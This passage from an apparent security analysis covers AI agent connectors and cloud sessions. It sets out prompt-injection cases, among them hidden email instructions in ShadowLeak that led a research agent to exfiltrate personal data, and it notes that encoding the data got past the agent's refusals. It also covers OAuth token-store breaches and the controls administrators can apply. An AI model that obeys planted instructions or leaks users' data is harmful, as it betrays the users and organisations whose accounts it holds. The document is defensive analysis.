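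This is called a zero-click attack because the user doesn't have to click on anything suspicious, but the user does have to upload the document and ask about it. OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025) incorrectly says the attack needs no user interaction.

*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack that needs no upload. It targets Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that spends several minutes gathering information for a report. The user had connected Gmail and allowed web browsing. An attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions, and the user later asked for research on the day's messages. The agent followed the instructions, found a name and address in another email, and sent them to the attacker's server in a URL.

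The agent refused direct requests, and later versions of the email worked only sometimes. The researchers reported success in every repeated test once they got the agent to encode the personal details before sending them, but they do not state how many tests they ran. Ten successes in ten tests would be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 69%. A separate summary, Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), gives a success rate of about half for a simpler version.

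The request left from OpenAI's servers, so neither the company's filters nor security software on the user's computer could detect it, and nothing appeared on the screen. Radware also found no limits on these addresses comparable to OpenAI's check on images. Moving connector calls to a server protects the credential by keeping it off the user's computer, but the company can't see data leaking from that server.

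Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers and confirmed the fix on 3 September. Radware doesn't explain what OpenAI changed, so outsiders can't judge whether the fix covers the whole class of attack or only the one Radware reported.

In all three demonstrations, the attacker got the user's data without getting the connector credential. In a note on the GitHub case, Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes this possible: access to private data, exposure to hostile instructions, and a way to send information out. Each control below removes part of that combination. The table gives the controls' likely effect on the three attacks, inferred from the researchers' descriptions rather than from tests.

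| Control | GitHub | ChatGPT and Google Drive | ShadowLeak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only access for the connector | Stops publication | No effect | No effect |
| Access to one repository, folder or mail label | Protects the private repositories | Protects other folders | Protects mail under other labels |
| Approval before each write | Works if the user checks the content | No effect, since the connector only reads | Works only if opening a web page counts as a write |
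| Blocking web addresses that the agent composed | No effect | Stops the leak | Stops the leak |
| MCP's rules on tokens | No effect | No effect | No effect |

### Read-only scopes and limits on what they cover

Read-only access prevents a compromised agent from deleting mail or sending it under the user's name, but it doesn't keep the mail confidential. In the two ChatGPT attacks, the agent only needed to read from the connected account, and the attackers got the text out by another route.

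Administrators have to consider connectors together. An agent with four connectors that can read private data and three tools that can reach outsiders has 4 × 3 = 12 possible routes for a leak. Adding a fourth tool that can reach outsiders creates four more. A reviewer who approves each connector separately could consider every one harmless and miss these routes.

Radware recommends separating reading from acting, with different scopes and service accounts for each. For the invoice task, one agent could read the messages and produce a list of amounts, and another could write the spreadsheet without seeing the mail. This separation is only useful if the list is restricted to something like dates and numbers, because free text can carry a hostile instruction to the second agent.

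Scopes are usually narrowed at the OAuth client, the registered application to which the service grants access. According to hi120ki, the vault in Managed Agents can't turn a token that permits reading and posting into a read-only one. In Claude's connector directory, all customers share one OAuth client per connector. A company that wants narrower scopes can add a custom connector with its own client, if the service lets the company restrict that client.

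Custom connectors can also widen access. Anthropic suggests that developers list a connector with safe defaults in its directory and offer business customers a version with more permissions as a custom connector. Anthropic reviews directory connectors but not custom ones.

MCP lets a client start with little access and request more later. If a token doesn't permit an action, the server refuses and names the scopes it needs, and the client can ask the user for a new token. Under the protocol, the client should also request its earlier scopes again to keep them. This prevents repeated consent screens, but permissions accumulate. Once a user has allowed Claude to send a reply, later tokens for that connector may also permit sending.

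Limiting access to particular resources works well for software projects. By default, GitHub restricts its Copilot agent's token to the repository where the agent is working. But according to Anthropic, a Claude Code cloud session can reach every repository that the connected GitHub account can see, even if the user installed Anthropic's GitHub app on only some of them. A user could reduce this access by connecting an account that can see fewer repositories.

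Invariant Labs proposes a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. This would have stopped Invariant's own attack, because the agent had to read the hostile issue in one repository and the private data in others. The rule also blocks legitimate work across several repositories, and it covers only GitHub, so an agent could still copy something from a connected mailbox into a public repository. Mail is also harder to divide for such a rule, since a supplier's hostile message and the genuine invoices belong in the same folder.

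### Approvals and the inspection of results

Managed Agents lets customers choose which of each connector's tools the agent may use freely, which need a person's approval every time, and which it may never use. In hi120ki's example for Notion, the agent can read pages freely, must ask before it creates one, and can't delete any. The user then sees few prompts, which should reduce approval fatigue.

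A list of permitted tools doesn't restrict how the agent uses them. Arora points out that such a list would have allowed every step of the GitHub attack, because the user had approved each tool. Asking for approval before every write would have given the user a chance to notice salary details in a public document. But the user would have had to read the whole text, and people delegate work to agents partly to avoid that.

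The tools can also change after the user approves them. Anthropic tells developers that they can add or alter tools on their MCP server at any time without submitting the connector for another review, and Claude uses the new version at the next connection. This lets developers fix bugs quickly, but Anthropic's original review doesn't cover later changes, and an approval given to a tool by name may apply to different behavior.

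Another approach is to inspect a connector's output before the model reads it. A filter can remove invisible text, which would have exposed or disabled the hidden instructions in both ChatGPT attacks. But it can't remove an instruction written as ordinary visible text, such as a supplier's request to copy in a new address on all future statements, which is sometimes genuine.

Classifiers are meant to recognize hostile instructions by their meaning. Anthropic's probes considerably reduced an adaptive attacker's success but didn't eliminate it. Invariant Labs says many commercial detectors miss its GitHub attack, though it sells a competing product and gives no detection rates. Radware considers filtering weak against this kind of attack and prefers comparing the agent's actions with the user's original request. That comparison would flag an agent that searched for API keys when asked for a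 summary. It would be less reliable for broad requests, such as "deal with my inbox", because almost any action could be part of the task.

### What the MCP authorization rules cover

Most of the authorization rules in the Model Context Protocol's current specification, published on 28 July 2026, deal with tokens that reach the wrong service. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the client to name the MCP server it wants a token for, and the server to reject any token issued for another server.

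The specification also forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the token it received from the client to another service. Suppose the invoice user connects an invoice-matching service that needs data from the company's accounting system. With passthrough, the accounting system would have to accept the token that Claude sent to the matching service. Anyone who broke into the matching service could then use that token to access the accounts directly, and the accounting system would have no separate record of who was acting.

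Under the current rule, the matching service must get its own token from the accounting system's authorization server. The company can cancel that token without disconnecting Claude, and Claude's token does not work on the accounting system. Similarly, Anthropic's proxy in Managed Agents does not pass on the session's token and uses a different credential for the outside service.

Another rule addresses a confused deputy problem that can arise during sign-in. Some MCP servers connect many clients to an outside service under a single identity. If a user has already approved that identity, an attacker might register a new client with the server and use the old approval to gain access. The server must therefore ask the user to consent to each new client.

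The July revision tightened the checks on who issued a token. If an authorization response identifies its sender, the client must confirm that the sender is the server it expected. The Agentic AI Foundation says changes like this make software less likely to accept a code or credential from the wrong context.

These rules work only where developers follow them. Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server without it can still comply with the protocol. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, says many servers still don't check whether a token was meant for them, although that requirement is not new. Anthropic announced in July that its products would soon support the new revision, but its connector documentation lists support for only three earlier revisions, the latest from November 2025.

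Full compliance would still leave the agent's own decisions unchecked, because the rules determine only which server accepts which token.

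## What running in the cloud does not remove: stored credentials, shared servers and the link to the user's device

Moving a Cowork session to Anthropic's servers closes the route that SharedRoot took, but other risks remain. Anthropic holds many users' connector credentials, its software has to keep those users' data apart on shared servers, and the desktop app can still give a cloud session access to the user's computer.

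Anthropic stores the connector credentials wherever a session runs. Even when a user connects a mailbox from the desktop app, the authorization passes through claude.ai, so a company that turns off cloud sessions still leaves its employees' mail tokens with Anthropic.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Salesloft's Drift is a chat agent for company websites. Customers connected Drift to services such as Salesforce, where companies keep their customer records, and Drift stored the OAuth tokens for those connections. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, attackers had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded code from it. They then entered Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the customers' tokens.

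*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers then exported large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. They searched the data for passwords, AWS keys and other credentials that would let them into more systems. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

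The tokens were genuine, so the attackers didn't have to break into each organization or exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Salesloft's advice to its partners points to a control that could have helped. Drift's legitimate traffic came only from a known list of network addresses, so a service that accepted Drift's tokens only from those addresses would have refused the attackers' requests, unless they came from inside Drift's own environment.

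The attackers also stole tokens for Drift's email feature and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only accounts specifically connected to Drift.

Central storage made the theft possible on this scale, but it also made part of the cleanup faster. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Salesloft also replaced its centrally managed client keys, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens at once. Customers who had connected Drift to another service with an API key had to revoke each key themselves at that service.

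Drift connected whole companies, and its Salesforce connection could retrieve a company's records in bulk. A Cowork connector usually has one person's access, so a single stolen token would often expose less. However, an agent vendor's credential store as a whole covers a wider range of services than Drift's, including personal mail and documents.

The other difference is how the company protects the tokens. Salesloft doesn't explain how it protected them inside its AWS environment. If Cowork uses an encrypted vault like the one in Managed Agents, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed, an attacker who copied the database could do little with it without the means to decrypt it. The Drift breach is therefore good evidence of how much a stolen token store can expose, but we can't infer much from it about how likely such a theft is at Anthropic.

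### Thefts from an agent product and through a software update

A closer parallel is Context.ai, which offered an office suite whose AI agents could act in users' other applications. In March 2026, the company stopped an intruder in its AWS environment. Its *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), published on 19 April, says the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens. Context.ai learned this only after the hosting company Vercel shared information with it, so for about a month it couldn't tell the affected users to revoke access.

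A Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, although Vercel itself was not a customer. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and then their Vercel account. The attacker then entered Vercel's systems and decrypted some of its customers' stored settings, which can include API keys. Vercel says the wider compromise may have affected hundreds of the tool's users in many organizations.

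In the Context.ai theft, an employee had given an agent product more access than it needed, and someone broke into the product. The theft didn't require prompt injection or a misbehaving model. Granting less access would have limited the damage, and Vercel's Google settings could have prevented the employee from granting so much.

Encrypting stored tokens helps less if the attacker controls the software that uses them. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) describes such a case at Klue, a market intelligence company. On 11 June 2026, attackers got in with an old API credential that Klue had created for an abandoned prototype. They added code that collected customers' OAuth tokens for Salesforce, Google Drive, Slack and other services. Klue had removed the code by 13 June, but the attackers had already copied customers' data.

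Decrypting credentials one at a time limits this risk but can't eliminate it, because software that makes connector calls has to handle usable credentials. Malicious code that ran for two days in a proxy that works this way could collect the credentials that sessions used during those days, but not those of a user who ran no sessions, unless the code could also retrieve them from the vault.

*The modern attack chain* (Help Net Security, 2026), an article by a security vendor, describes the same pattern in a breach at Composio but gives few details. According to the article, attackers used to steal a mailbox to reach other accounts, but a stolen token can now give them access to the mailbox itself, which lets them request password resets and sign-in links for other services.

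### Whether a central store is safer than tokens on each device

Let n be the number of users, p the chance that an attacker steals a given user's tokens from their own device in a year, and q the chance that an attacker steals the whole central store in that year. The average number of users affected per year is then:

- n × p if each device keeps its own tokens
- n × q if one store keeps them all

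Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are a million users, p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 10,000. Thefts from devices would then affect about 1,000 users every year, while thefts from the central store would affect an average of 100. The central store would be ten times safer on average, but its worst case would be worse, because it would usually lose nothing and then, very rarely, lose everyone's tokens at once.

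The two chances also respond differently to growth. As the product gains users, q may rise, because a store holding a million users' credentials is worth far more effort to an attacker than one holding a thousand users'. Central storage doesn't remove the device risk, because a user who keeps webmail open in a browser still has a usable login on the computer.

Claude Desktop on third-party model providers instead keeps connector credentials on the device. The app encrypts some of them with the operating system's secure storage. But Anthropic says that on Windows and Linux the app keeps sign-ins to some plugin servers in an unencrypted file, which any program running under the user's account can read. Harmonic Security says this edition also has no Compliance API. A company that chooses this edition to avoid storing credentials centrally therefore has to protect each computer and collect its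 own records.

### Software that keeps customers apart

A cloud service usually stores many customers' records in the same systems, and its software selects the right ones for each request. If the software skips one identity check or returns a saved answer to the wrong person, one customer can see another's data. Separate session sandboxes don't prevent these mistakes, because they happen on servers outside the sandboxes.

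A bug in Asana's MCP server, which connects the company's project management software to AI tools, might have let users see projects, tasks and other information from other organizations for 34 days. UpGuard (2025) reports that Asana released the server on 1 May 2025 and discovered the bug on 4 June, and that the bug had apparently been there from the start. The MCP user's permissions limited the exposure, and Asana found no sign that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed the data.

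Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers and lists comments and uploaded files among the data at risk. Asana notified customers on 16 June, twelve days after the discovery. The server was back online after 17 June, according to SANS (2025), and Asana reset every connection, so users had to reconnect manually.

Asana also asked customers to look through what they had recently retrieved and delete anything that belonged to someone else. This is harder when an agent has read the data, because it may have mixed another company's task descriptions into a summary or saved them in its memory, and the user may not recognize that they belong to someone else.

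Anthropic says that for Cowork's cloud sessions, "every stored record is scoped to your organization and account." If its software enforces this on every request, a user at one company can't retrieve another company's sessions or files. The Asana bug could still have affected a Claude user, because the mistake was on Asana's server and each connected service has to keep its own customers' data separate.

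No independent test of how well Anthropic separates one organization's data from another's appears to be public. Such a test would use accounts in two organizations and try to read one's files, session history and connector results from the other. Harmonic Security reported in September 2026 that no Anthropic page said whether Cowork falls within the company's SOC 2 or ISO audits, which are outside reviews of its security controls. It advises customers to ask for a written answer. Inclusion in an audit would be useful evidence, but an auditor can confirm that a control exists without trying every way around it.

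### A local file request from a cloud session

Suppose the session runs in the cloud and the invoices are on the user's laptop. The sandbox can't contact the laptop directly, because Anthropic blocks it from private network addresses. From Anthropic's description, a request to read one invoice works as follows:

1. The user connects the invoice folder in the desktop app and leaves the app open and online.
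2. The model requests the file, and the agent loop in the cloud passes on the request.
3. Anthropic's servers relay the request to the desktop app.
4. Before the call runs, Anthropic's software checks it against the connected folders and the user's permissions.
5. The app reads the file and returns its contents, which the session then processes on Anthropic's servers.

This route exposes much less than the mount in SharedRoot. An attacker who gains root in the cloud sandbox can make requests but has no direct access to the host disk. Because the agent loop runs in the same sandbox, hostile code there could probably request every file in the invoice folder without involving the model, but a request for a file in another folder should fail.

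That depends on where the check in step 4 runs, which Anthropic does not specify. An attacker who controlled the relay could skip the check if it runs only on Anthropic's servers, but not if it runs in the desktop app. Device management settings on the computer also restrict what cloud sessions can reach through the app, which suggests that the app enforces at least some of the rules.

According to Harmonic Security, Cowork cannot access certain files, including SSH keys, AWS and Google Cloud credentials, and the profile files that command shells run automatically. These are the kinds of file that made SharedRoot so dangerous. Cowork also asks before it permanently deletes a file, even when the user has turned off other approvals. That protection covers deletion, so a compromised agent with write access might still overwrite the invoices. Anthropic recommends a dedicated working folder and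 backups.

Like the connector proxy, the check allows a request caused by a hostile invoice, as long as the request names a file in a connected folder. Once the agent has opened a file, the file's contents are on Anthropic's servers, which may be a problem for a company that allows certain documents only on its own computers.

A task for the desktop can also start on a phone. Pluto Security describes Dispatch, which sends a message from the Claude phone app through Anthropic's servers to a part of the desktop app that starts a session. Someone who took over a user's Claude account might be able to send tasks to the user's computer this way, although this is inferred from the design, not from a reported attack. Anthropic's description of the device and sign-in requirements for cloud sessions doesn't mention Dispatch. Harmonic Security saw Dispatch on a Team plan in September and found no documented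 switch for administrators.

### Local MCP servers

Local MCP servers run on the user's laptop, and a cloud session calls them through the desktop app. This is consistent with both Anthropic's architecture overview, which says local MCP servers don't run in cloud sessions, and Anthropic's page on cloud sessions, which lists them among the things those sessions can reach.

The connected-folder limit applies to Claude's own file tools, not to separate programs. If the user has installed a local server that searches documents, a cloud session might use it to read a payroll file from a folder the user never connected. The software checks whether the session may call the server's search tool, but the server's code determines which files that tool can open.

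### The user's logged-in browser

In both the built-in browser and the user's own Chrome, the agent has the same access as whoever is logged in. When a session runs in Chrome's side panel, Claude can see the current page, even if it is behind a login.

This can undo limits on a connector. Suppose the invoice user's mail connector has a token that only permits reading messages, but webmail is open in Chrome. Claude could still send a message from the web page. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude tries a connector first, then a browser, then the screen. Anthropic does not explain whether Claude moves on to the browser when a connector exists but an administrator has blocked the action. An organization that blocks sending in the connector should therefore restrict the browser too.

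The default restrictions on websites have also loosened. The Cloud Security Alliance reported in July that Anthropic blocked banking sites by default. By September, according to Harmonic Security, it blocked only adult content and known pirate sites. It required the user's permission for banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges, and still didn't block health portals or companies' internal tools. A permission prompt helps only if the user can tell that the visit isn't part of the task, which is difficult when the task involves a bank.

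### Computer use

With computer use, Claude works directly in the user's applications, and Anthropic states that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications." The feature is in beta on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans and is not available on Team or Enterprise plans.

Claude asks for permission before it uses each application, and users can block applications entirely. Some, such as trading platforms, are blocked by default. The Cloud Security Alliance's claim that computer use has no permission checks is therefore too strong. But permission applies to the whole application, so once the user has approved a mail program, Claude doesn't need separate permission for each click in it.

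The limits on Claude's other tools don't apply when it works through an approved application. It can open, change or delete files outside the connected folders, without Cowork's deletion prompt. If the user approves the computer's file manager, the folder limit is of little use. Permission for one application can also affect another, because a link that Claude clicks in a mail program may open in Chrome. Anthropic says it can prevent Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. Opening the link may be enough to leak any data in its address.

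In Gray Swan's benchmark, injection attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded more often when the model operated a screen, where the boundary is weakest, than when it wrote code or called tools. Anthropic scans for prompt injection while Claude uses the computer and advises against using the feature for financial, legal or medical work.

### How administrators can close each path

| Path | Control | What users lose |
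| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud sessions | Turn them off and keep Cowork on the desktop | Cowork on the web and phones, and tasks that run while the computer is off |
| Files on the computer | Limit which folders users may connect | Work with files stored elsewhere |
| Local MCP servers | Set `isLocalDevMcpEnabled` to false | Plugins' local tools and links to programs on the computer |
| Desktop extensions | Set `isDesktopExtensionEnabled` to false | Tools that users install as extensions |
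| Browsers | Turn off both Claude in Chrome and the built-in browser | Work on sites that have no connector |
| Actions through connectors | Block tools that write or send | Replies, edits and updates by the agent |

According to Anthropic, device management policy can't control what a cloud session does on Anthropic's servers, but it does control the desktop app, and therefore what the session can reach on the user's computer. Harmonic Security says, less precisely, that the policy doesn't apply to cloud sessions.

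Anthropic also says that once an administrator disables local MCP servers, cloud sessions can use only the folder-limited file tools on that computer. Read literally, this rules out the browser too. But the browsers have their own switches, and Harmonic Security reports that on Enterprise plans both browsers were enabled by default starting on 10 September 2026, unless the organization had already disabled them. An administrator who wants no browser access should turn both browsers off with those switches and test the result.

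The app now blocks MCP servers or extensions if it can't read an administrator's settings for them. Harmonic Security dates this change to late August. Before then, the app ignored unreadable settings, so a typo could have left a tool available without warning.

An employee could bypass their organization's limits on cloud sessions, browsers and computer use by signing in to a personal Max account on a work computer. Tenant restrictions can prevent this on Enterprise plans, but Team plans don't have them.

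Individuals on Pro, Max and Ultra have fewer settings, but they can close the desktop app. A cloud session will then keep running without access to the computer's files, MCP servers, browsers or screen.

### Cloud and local execution compared

| | Cloud session | Local session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can read the data | Anthropic's servers process the files that Claude opens and store the session in the user's account | Files and history stay on the computer, but text the model reads still goes to Anthropic |
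| What a sandbox escape reaches | Anthropic's infrastructure, and possibly other customers' sessions if further barriers fail | The user's computer, starting with the files their account can open |
| Who can inspect the activity | The company, through Anthropic's records, but not with its own endpoint software | The company, through Anthropic's records and partly through its own endpoint software |
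| What happens when the device is offline | The session continues without the computer's files, programs and browser | The agent can't contact the model, so work stops |

Anthropic says its infrastructure for cloud sessions is separate from its corporate, research and training systems, but it doesn't describe what an attacker would find immediately after an escape, so the second row is hard to judge. An escape in the cloud could harm more people than one on a laptop. But Anthropic can update its servers as soon as a fix is ready, while a flaw in the local virtual machine remains until each user's app has updated.

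For most individual users, the cloud is probably the safer choice. They have no security team watching their computer, a local escape would expose their own files, and Anthropic holds their connector credentials either way. A company with well-managed computers and documents that must stay on them has a better reason to keep sessions local, provided its guest kernels are up to date and the host shares only the connected folders.

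The invoice user can avoid most of the device risk by uploading the forty invoices to a cloud session and closing the desktop app. The agent can still read the mailbox through the connector and produce the spreadsheet. However, Anthropic stores copies of the invoices, and the mail token stays on its servers until the user disconnects the mailbox.
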